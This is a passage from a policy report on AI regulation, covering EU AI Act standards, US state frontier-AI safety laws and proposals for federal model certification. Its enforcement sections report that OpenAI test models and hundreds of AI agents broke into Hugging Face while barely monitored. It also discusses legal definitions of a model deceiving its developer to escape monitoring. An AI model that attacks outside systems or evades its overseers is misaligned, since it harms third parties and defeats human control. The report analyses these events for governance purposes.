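5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
6. **Citation.** The Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard then gain the presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission's final assessment therefore took at most about three of the 41 months since the first request.

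EN 18286 mainly supports one article of the Act, Article 17, on how a company organises its work, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". A company that follows the standard will have procedures for testing its recruitment software, but the company needs the other standards for a presumption that the software is accurate or treats applicants fairly.

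### Why the standards were late

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards. That month, the European Trade Union Confederation's newsletter on the committee's work, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), warned of delays. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* acknowledged that by late 2025 the Commission was urging delivery of the "long-overdue" standards.

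Part of the delay probably came from starting early, because the experts had to write methods for a law whose wording was still changing. They also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI. The European Commission concluded that the standard's concept of "risk" was too different from the Act's and that its overall aim was different. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The Commission later said they had found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

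In autumn 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC first postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports. In October they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) adds that a new calendar set strict deadlines for handling comments.

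According to the law firm CMS, some committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that working groups will still see each draft and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. But it also says that the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the next edition if it skips the formal vote. A standard could therefore gain legal effect before the committee has addressed objections to it.

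Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed most of the main standards as still in development in July 2026. Three of the drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity, had by then reached the public:

| Standard | Subject | Latest stage |
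|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality of data sets | In development, July 2026 |
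| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

EN 18286, the quality management standard, took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in about May 2027 and others later. Skipping the formal vote could save time, but the experts may need longer to agree on risk or bias than on quality management.

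JTC 21 has not been especially slow compared with other European standards work. According to the Commission, a European standard takes six years to develop on average, and EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to citation. The original deadline allowed less than two years for a subject with few settled methods.

### What a missing standard means for a company

Standards are voluntary, so a company can in principle comply with the AI Act without them. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including recruitment software, don't need third-party approval. The company checks its own system, declares that it complies and puts it on the market. If there is no standard, it has to decide for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" data, and an authority may later disagree and fine it.

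An aircraft manufacturer that has negotiated special conditions with officials knows what it has to prove. A maker of recruitment software has no equivalent officials to negotiate with. It can enter the market sooner, but with less certainty that its evidence is good enough.

For biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, a missing standard also changes who assesses the system. A developer that applies harmonised standards in full may assess its own system. Without such standards, it must generally use a notified body, an outside organisation that governments have authorised to carry out these assessments. Late standards can therefore lead to more independent scrutiny as well as higher costs.

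### The Digital Omnibus changes the dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of compliance methods. The duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards, common specifications or guidelines existed, or 12 months after for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Without that confirmation, the duties would have applied on fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

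Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is now law, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that it took effect on 27 July 2026:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
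| AI in products already subject to EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's version would have made companies less likely to face a duty with no recognised method of meeting it. However, companies would not have known when to be ready, and committee members whose employers preferred a later start would have had a reason to draft slowly. Fixed dates avoid both problems but could again leave companies without a recognised method, because the duties will apply on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

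Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't fix. But a delay is reasonable if the main problem is that compliance methods are missing. It does leave people such as job applicants waiting 16 months longer for the Act's protection, although equality and data protection law still apply in the meantime.

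### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* summarises its count:

- 55% represented companies or consultancies
- 16% (23 people) came from academia
- 9% (13 people) represented civil society.

The remaining fifth belonged to none of these groups. The campaigners had no official list of affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's employers. The membership count is also an imperfect guide to influence, because an expert who drafts every week has more influence than one who seldom attends. In addition, some consultants work for public bodies or small firms.

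JTC 21's group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. This appears to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's count, but self-employed consultants could explain much of the difference if one side counted them as corporate and the other as independent. Outsiders can't check because the full results are on a platform closed to the public. The Observatory's figures are a useful warning, but neither source establishes who controls the text of the standards.

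The Commission also defends a large role for industry on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. An association of small businesses, rather than a large company, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also funds participation by other interests, with average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standards work, not just AI. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to contribute.

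The campaigners wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including rules on conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weak one against disclosing them, since an engineer could name their employer and stay on the committee. EUROCAE's aviation committee publishes its chairs' affiliations without any obvious harm.

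### Engineers and fundamental rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making under the proposed AI Act. The Act requires a company to judge the remaining risk "acceptable" and to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. A standard that sets tests for these requirements has to decide, at least partly, what they mean.

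Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and 100 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. Software that picks exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors, but it shortlists 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To shortlist 40% of each group, it would have to reject 20 qualified men and accept 20 unqualified women. An engineer can measure both error rates and shortlisting rates but can't determine by measurement which of them the law should require to be equal. The definition of "qualified" may also reflect past discrimination, for example if it rewards an unbroken career.

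Aviation regulators could at least start from accident records, but there is no comparable record for deciding how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable. The people who bear the risk are also usually not the company's customers.

A standard can require a process instead of setting a number. For example, the company might have to identify whose rights are at stake, consult those people, test several measures of fairness and justify its choice. This leaves the decision open but gives companies less certainty. It also fits awkwardly with the criteria the Commission uses to assess standards, which call for reproducible tests and wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

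The strongest reply to the objection is that following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act requirements it covers, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law. Rights organisations such as Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, also take part in the drafting. These safeguards help, but a court case usually comes after the harm, and applicants may never learn that software rejected them. It would be safer for legislators or equality authorities to decide what counts as fair and for engineers to specify how to measure it.

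### How the courts made standards part of the law

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, sued a supplier over crushed rock that had cracked the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre. The rock was supposed to meet an Irish version of a harmonised standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret such a standard, and in October 2016 the Court ruled that it did. The standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it and compliance was voluntary, because legislation gave it legal effects once the Commission had published its reference.

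In March 2024 the Court went further and held that people's interest in being able to read the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission had cited those commercial interests when it refused to give two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, four harmonised standards on the safety of toys and on nickel in consumer products. People have no equally clear right to read the ASTM standards for small aircraft.

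The right to read a standard, however, comes late. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. On that interpretation, the 2024 judgment now covers EN 18286 but not the drafts on risk or bias, or the minutes that would show who asked for a change. Anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but by then the experts have already made most of the choices.

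Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the content of standards meaningfully, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

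The case law also affects how easily a method can change. After the 2016 judgment, the Commission wrote new guidance for checking standards and began citing them in the legislation section of the Official Journal. When JTC 21 revises a standard, companies that follow the new edition gain the presumption of conformity only after the Commission assesses and cites it. Until then, the older edition may be legally safer even if the newer one is technically better. Assessment and citation took three months for EN 18286, which suggests the delay is modest for one standard, but it could grow if many revisions arrive together.

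Accountability is still divided. The committee decides the technical content, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere with that content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Parliament and member states can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. These controls do not let public authorities write a replacement for a method they reject.

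### The fallback: common specifications

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write the compliance method itself, as "common specifications". It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't meet the request or adequately address fundamental rights. A further condition is that the Commission doesn't expect to be able to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Companies that follow a common specification get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard.

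Common specifications would make a public institution responsible for difficult choices about rights, and anyone could read them free of charge. As a fallback, they would also be more rigid than the harmonised standards they replaced. A company that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, whereas a company that departs from a harmonised standard only has to meet the Act's requirements.

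The European Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to use its power to write specifications, because standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Writing specifications would also require technical staff, whom the AI Office needs to supervise frontier models.

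In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform of standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the reform would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let companies use interim results to help show compliance. It would also put standards developed under EU law in free public repositories. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the reform may come too late for the AI standards that companies need by December 2027.

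## US state laws that let developers write their own safety methods

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The developer writes the plan and does not need an official to approve it before releasing a model. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

### Nearly the same text in three states

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a developer of frontier models that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had argued that such laws should cover large developers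 rather than particular models or uses, but the states set thresholds for both the model and the developer.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses only internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

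New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat the ten topics almost word for word. New York's act is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
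| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing with the state before operating | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

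In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties in the table.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a de facto national standard. The laws' shared definitions and topics support the second view. A company that reports within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit will have met the strictest version of most duties.

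### Who sets the objective

The laws name the harm developers must address. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading human control.

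However, none of the laws limits how likely such an incident may be. Aircraft manufacturers must meet the FAA's published limits using a method the FAA accepts. A frontier developer writes its own method and much of the objective, because it decides at what capability the danger begins, which tests reveal it, and how much risk may remain after safeguards. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

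Earlier bills came closer to the aviation model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the amended RAISE Act omits it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier California proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch".

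These laws come closest to a presumption of compliance in their provisions on federal rules. California may designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer that declares it will follow that document is "deemed in compliance" with the state's reporting duty. In Illinois, following a designated federal document counts as compliance with the whole Act, but the document must also require equivalent independent audits. The states have no procedure for endorsing or rejecting a method that a developer writes itself.

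### Management-based regulation

Legal scholars call this type of law management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish it from other types by the stage at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or steps a firm must use, and a performance-based rule specifies the result it must reach. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan how it will control a risk, and often to carry out the plan.

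Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for letting firms write their own safety plans is strongest when officials can't easily measure results and when firms differ too much, or change too fast, for regulators to prescribe one technology. Frontier AI meets the first condition because nobody can count the catastrophes a safeguard has prevented. It meets the second mainly because developers' methods change quickly. The few frontier developers use broadly similar methods, so differences between them are a weaker reason for letting each write its own plan.

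One of the paper's examples is food safety. American meat processors must identify where contamination could occur, set a limit for each of those points, monitor it and correct any breach. Inspectors don't approve the plan in advance, but they can examine it and take samples, and a firm breaks the rules if it ships contaminated food. The state AI laws have no equivalent rule against releasing a dangerous model, so a developer could follow its framework, report everything on time and still release one without violating SB 53.

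Coglianese and Lazer also warn that firms may not carry out costly plans. In their model, a firm that has made a plan carries it out only if

*M* > −*P*₂

where *M* is what the firm gains or loses by carrying it out, and *P*₂ is the penalty it expects for not doing so. Suppose a promised safeguard would delay a model by a month and cost the developer $40 million, which is about a month's revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. *M* is then −$40 million. Even if the developer were certain to pay California's maximum for one violation, *P*₂ would be only $1 million, and breaking the promise would be cheaper. Lawsuits, lost customers and angry employees can raise the real cost well above the fine, and a developer may commit several violations at once. But the statutory penalty alone is a weak reason to keep an expensive promise.

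Two decades later, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommended this kind of regulation for AI. They cite studies that found less toxic pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the planning rules for food took effect. This is useful evidence that compulsory planning can change behaviour, though researchers could measure both of these outcomes. They also say that success is never guaranteed and depends on continuing human oversight. For AI tools with a bad record, they suggest that regulators might have to approve the firm's plan.

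### A threshold the developer can move

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework shows what such a plan contains. A model reaches the framework's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

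In July 2025 OpenAI applied this threshold to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Its evaluations included questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but as a precaution treated it as High. The safeguards included automated monitors that screened conversations for dangerous biology.

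Now suppose a developer with the same threshold decides next month that "meaningful" help must at least triple a novice's chance of success. A model that doubles it would no longer need the safeguards. Under SB 53, the attorney general's position would depend on what the company did and when:

| What the developer does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases the model without the safeguards while the old threshold applies | Violation, because it broke its own framework |
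| Changes the threshold, then publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days | No violation |
| Changes the threshold and publishes nothing for two months | Violation |
| Publishes a weak but honest justification | No violation |
| Claims that its tests support the change when it knows they don't | Violation, because the statement is misleading |

The attorney general couldn't use SB 53 to restore the old threshold or keep the model off the market. Developers also have 30 days to publish a change to their framework, so one could make the change on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The transparency report due at release might reveal the change, but it only has to summarise the assessments.

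A framework becomes binding when a developer publishes it, much as a specification does when it enters an aircraft's certification basis, except that the developer can rewrite the framework alone. Making commitments binding gives companies a reason to promise less, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. When Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company can therefore make ambitious public promises without making all of them enforceable.

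### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

The leading companies have revised their safety policies in both directions:

- In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its framework. It also allowed itself to relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, subject to conditions such as announcing the change.
- In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders, shortly before applying that standard to a model for the first time.
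- In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended some safety reviews to large internal deployments.
- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and promised regular public risk reports.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its commitments over two years. The list supports much of that criticism, though it also includes additions. Some revisions may have been sensible, since a company that wrote a threshold in 2023 knew much less about its future models. The problem is that no outside body had to decide which revisions were sensible.

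Developers also interpret the frameworks they write. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A court might reject that reading, but OpenAI wrote the text and benefits from its ambiguity.

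### Open methods and a missing minimum

Defenders of these laws first point to how limited the evidence on AI safety is. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, which warns that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. A company that writes its own methods can also replace an outdated evaluation in weeks, whereas the FAA kept one circular on system safety for 36 years.

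Publication also lets outsiders compare companies with one another and check each company's conduct against its own promises. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published a framework. Comparisons between companies are less useful when each company defines its own risk levels, as under the EU's code of practice.

ARI's main objection, that no law requires a developer's practices to "adequately address the risks", identifies the more serious weakness. Limited knowledge is a good reason to leave the tests unspecified, but it doesn't justify omitting a minimum result. The British officials who derived the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft also had only rough figures. A ban on "unreasonable risk" would be much vaguer than that limit and would leave companies less certain of their legal position, but it would let an attorney general challenge a threshold that was plainly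 too high.

The statutes also fix the definition of a frontier model, which may become outdated. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but the legislature has to make the change. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust the EU's threshold itself. New York's law is more flexible about disclosure because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation.

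### What auditors could check in Illinois

From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

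The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. Much of this involves checking whether the developer followed its own framework. In the weapons example, an auditor could find out whether the company ran the promised tests, whether the results crossed the threshold and whether the monitors were working on the day of release. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. Outsiders can't establish any of this from a published summary.

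But the Act gives the auditor no external standard for deciding whether the threshold was low enough. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely cover how dangerous a model is allowed to be. The auditor may recommend improvements to the developer's compliance, and a series of critical reports could embarrass a company into raising its standards. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, much as Boeing paid the employees who made findings for the FAA. However, an outside firm with other clients should find it easier to deliver bad news than an employee would.

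The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that copy too, for example to protect trade secrets. Officials may therefore have to rely on the auditor's judgement where the evidence is most sensitive.

### Enforcement so far

Of the three laws, only California's is already in force, and no court appears to have imposed a penalty under it. The first major case arose after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

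California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under strict control. It also alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company days later. The complaint's heading cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

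Those laws have practical advantages for a prosecutor. SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas the complaint also seeks an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models. The break-in is also hard to fit within SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Two of the definition's four categories require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A state could have trouble proving this because the developer was barely monitoring its agents. However, SB 53 requires developers to plan for risks from internal use, so it covers testing before release more clearly than the EU's AI Act does.

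The Midas Project has also alleged that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, this is the kind of violation SB 53 handles best, because an official can check whether a document exists without judging how safe a model is.

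Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. In November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which models acted without human control. Courts may use such general laws to set the minimum standard that SB 53 left out, but they would do so case by case and after the harm had occurred.

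### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself repeal those laws.

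SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress had not overridden it by early December 2026, although Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a burst of federal proposals in June. A later proposal, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would leave states free to go beyond a federal minimum. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers could still publish frameworks, but no state could fine them under these Acts for ignoring their own frameworks.

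## Proposals for a national frontier AI regime

A federal law could set the minimum standard that the state laws lack. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several designs, which differ in who would set that standard and how easily the methods for meeting it could be revised.

### A type certificate for AI models

*Certified Safe* (2024) follows the aviation model most closely. It proposes approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the evidence of tests. The design adapts the FAA's type certificate to any AI model that a developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computation. The developer would go through five steps:

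1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's capabilities to grow. The regulator also verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a certification basis and a plan. The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
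3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for releasing it.
5. The developer also receives instructions for continued safety, which set its duties after release.

Suppose the regulator's list requires that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer might build a realistic copy of such a network, give the model a hacker's tools and let it try 20 times. Even if every attempt fails, the developer can only say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 14% of the time, and someone has to decide whether that is low enough. The deployment card could also restrict release, for example by allowing the developer to provide access through its own servers but not to publish the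 weights.

The statute need only bar anyone from training or releasing a model above the threshold without approval. The regulator would write the detailed requirements for each model separately, so it could change them for the next model without new legislation.

However, special conditions in aviation only fill gaps in existing specifications. An AI regulator would start with almost no specifications, so nearly the whole list would consist of special conditions. The regulator would also write the list during training, which would let officials respond to abilities as they appear. But the developer would have to commit to a training run, at a cost of more than $100 million even in 2024, before it knew what requirements the model had to meet.

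*Certified Safe* names five obstacles:

- Developers could use a model without approval, for instance inside the company.
- The regulator needs a list of requirements that is specific enough to test and complete enough to show that a model is ready for release.
- Researchers need to create reliable experiments for each requirement.
- A computation threshold may be a poor way to separate safe models from dangerous ones.
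- The process must not burden American developers so heavily that it stifles innovation.

The first obstacle has looked more serious since July 2026, when OpenAI models still in testing broke into Hugging Face. A check at release would have come too late, and the training authorisation, which would have applied earlier, would have helped only if officials had noticed that the test environment was weak.

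The second and third obstacles are harder to overcome because an approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for urgent work on evaluation techniques and the conditions for release before approval regulation begins.

The fifth obstacle is mainly the time that approval takes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that waited half a year for approval could therefore lose its lead over foreign competitors, even if every American company had to wait equally long.

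### Principles first, rules later

Because reliable tests are lacking, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) takes a different starting point. The handbook chapter compares two ways to write a safety requirement. Principle-based regulation sets a broad aim, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Rule-based regulation specifies what developers must do, such as test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol.

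A specific rule gives companies more certainty and is easier to enforce, but it can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts to new circumstances and suits a regulator that doesn't yet know which conduct would best serve its aim, but it costs more to enforce and gives companies less certainty. Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. For each requirement, they ask what limit to place on its specificity, and then who should specify it.

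They apply these questions to nine safety practices, which match a list the British government published in 2023. One is model evaluation and red-teaming (adversarial testing). The requirement could take at least three forms:

| Level of detail | Possible requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Keep frontier models safe and secure | A developer might conclude that it needn't test at all |
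| Intermediate | Test for dangerous capabilities before release, using the best available methods | Developers and officials may disagree about which methods are best |
| Specific rule | Follow a named test protocol | The protocol may stop being informative |

The intermediate form is probably as specific as a statute should be. Testing is common enough for a legislature to require it, but individual tests quickly become outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most AI benchmarks become too easy within years or even months.

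The second question is who should choose the protocol. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, while regulators are better at judging them than at writing detailed rules. On those assumptions, the developer would propose a protocol and the regulator would decide whether it was good enough. If a protocol worked well at several companies, the regulator could publish it as an accepted method for all developers.

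For the same reasons, they advise governments to start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, having regulators and third parties oversee compliance closely, and urgently building up the regulators' capacity. They add that some requirements can be specific rules from the start, and that the whole system should probably become more rule-based over time.

Aviation regulation shows that a requirement can be specific without being hard to change. The FAA's figure of one in a billion is more specific than "extremely improbable" but easier to revise, because only the phrase is in a regulation. An AI regulator could likewise adopt more specific methods over time without asking the legislature to write them into the statute.

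The advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects them might reasonably prefer more rules. Events since 2025 bear on all seven:

| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly | Supports it. OpenAI's chief scientist expects new "transformative capabilities" but doesn't know what they will be. |
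| Many safety practices are still new | Partly supports it. The EU's code sets exact rules for reporting incidents but lets developers choose their own risk tiers. |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Supports it. Most safety measures in the code's third draft had precedents at AI companies. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Mostly supports it. OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But both companies delayed some training in 2026 at a cost to themselves. |
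| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Strongly supports it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, and the EU reportedly learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post. |
| Regulators are better at judging company practices than at setting detailed rules | Little evidence so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only in August 2026. |
| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Supports it for most large companies. Many signed the EU's code without a presumption of compliance, though Meta refused and cited legal uncertainty. |

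The fifth and sixth assumptions are in some tension. Judging a developer's safety case also takes expertise and information, as the FAA found with the 737 MAX. If a government adopts principles without building the capacity to oversee them, developers will in practice decide what the principles mean. In that case, a few clear rules might protect the public better, even if somewhat crude, because a small staff could enforce them.

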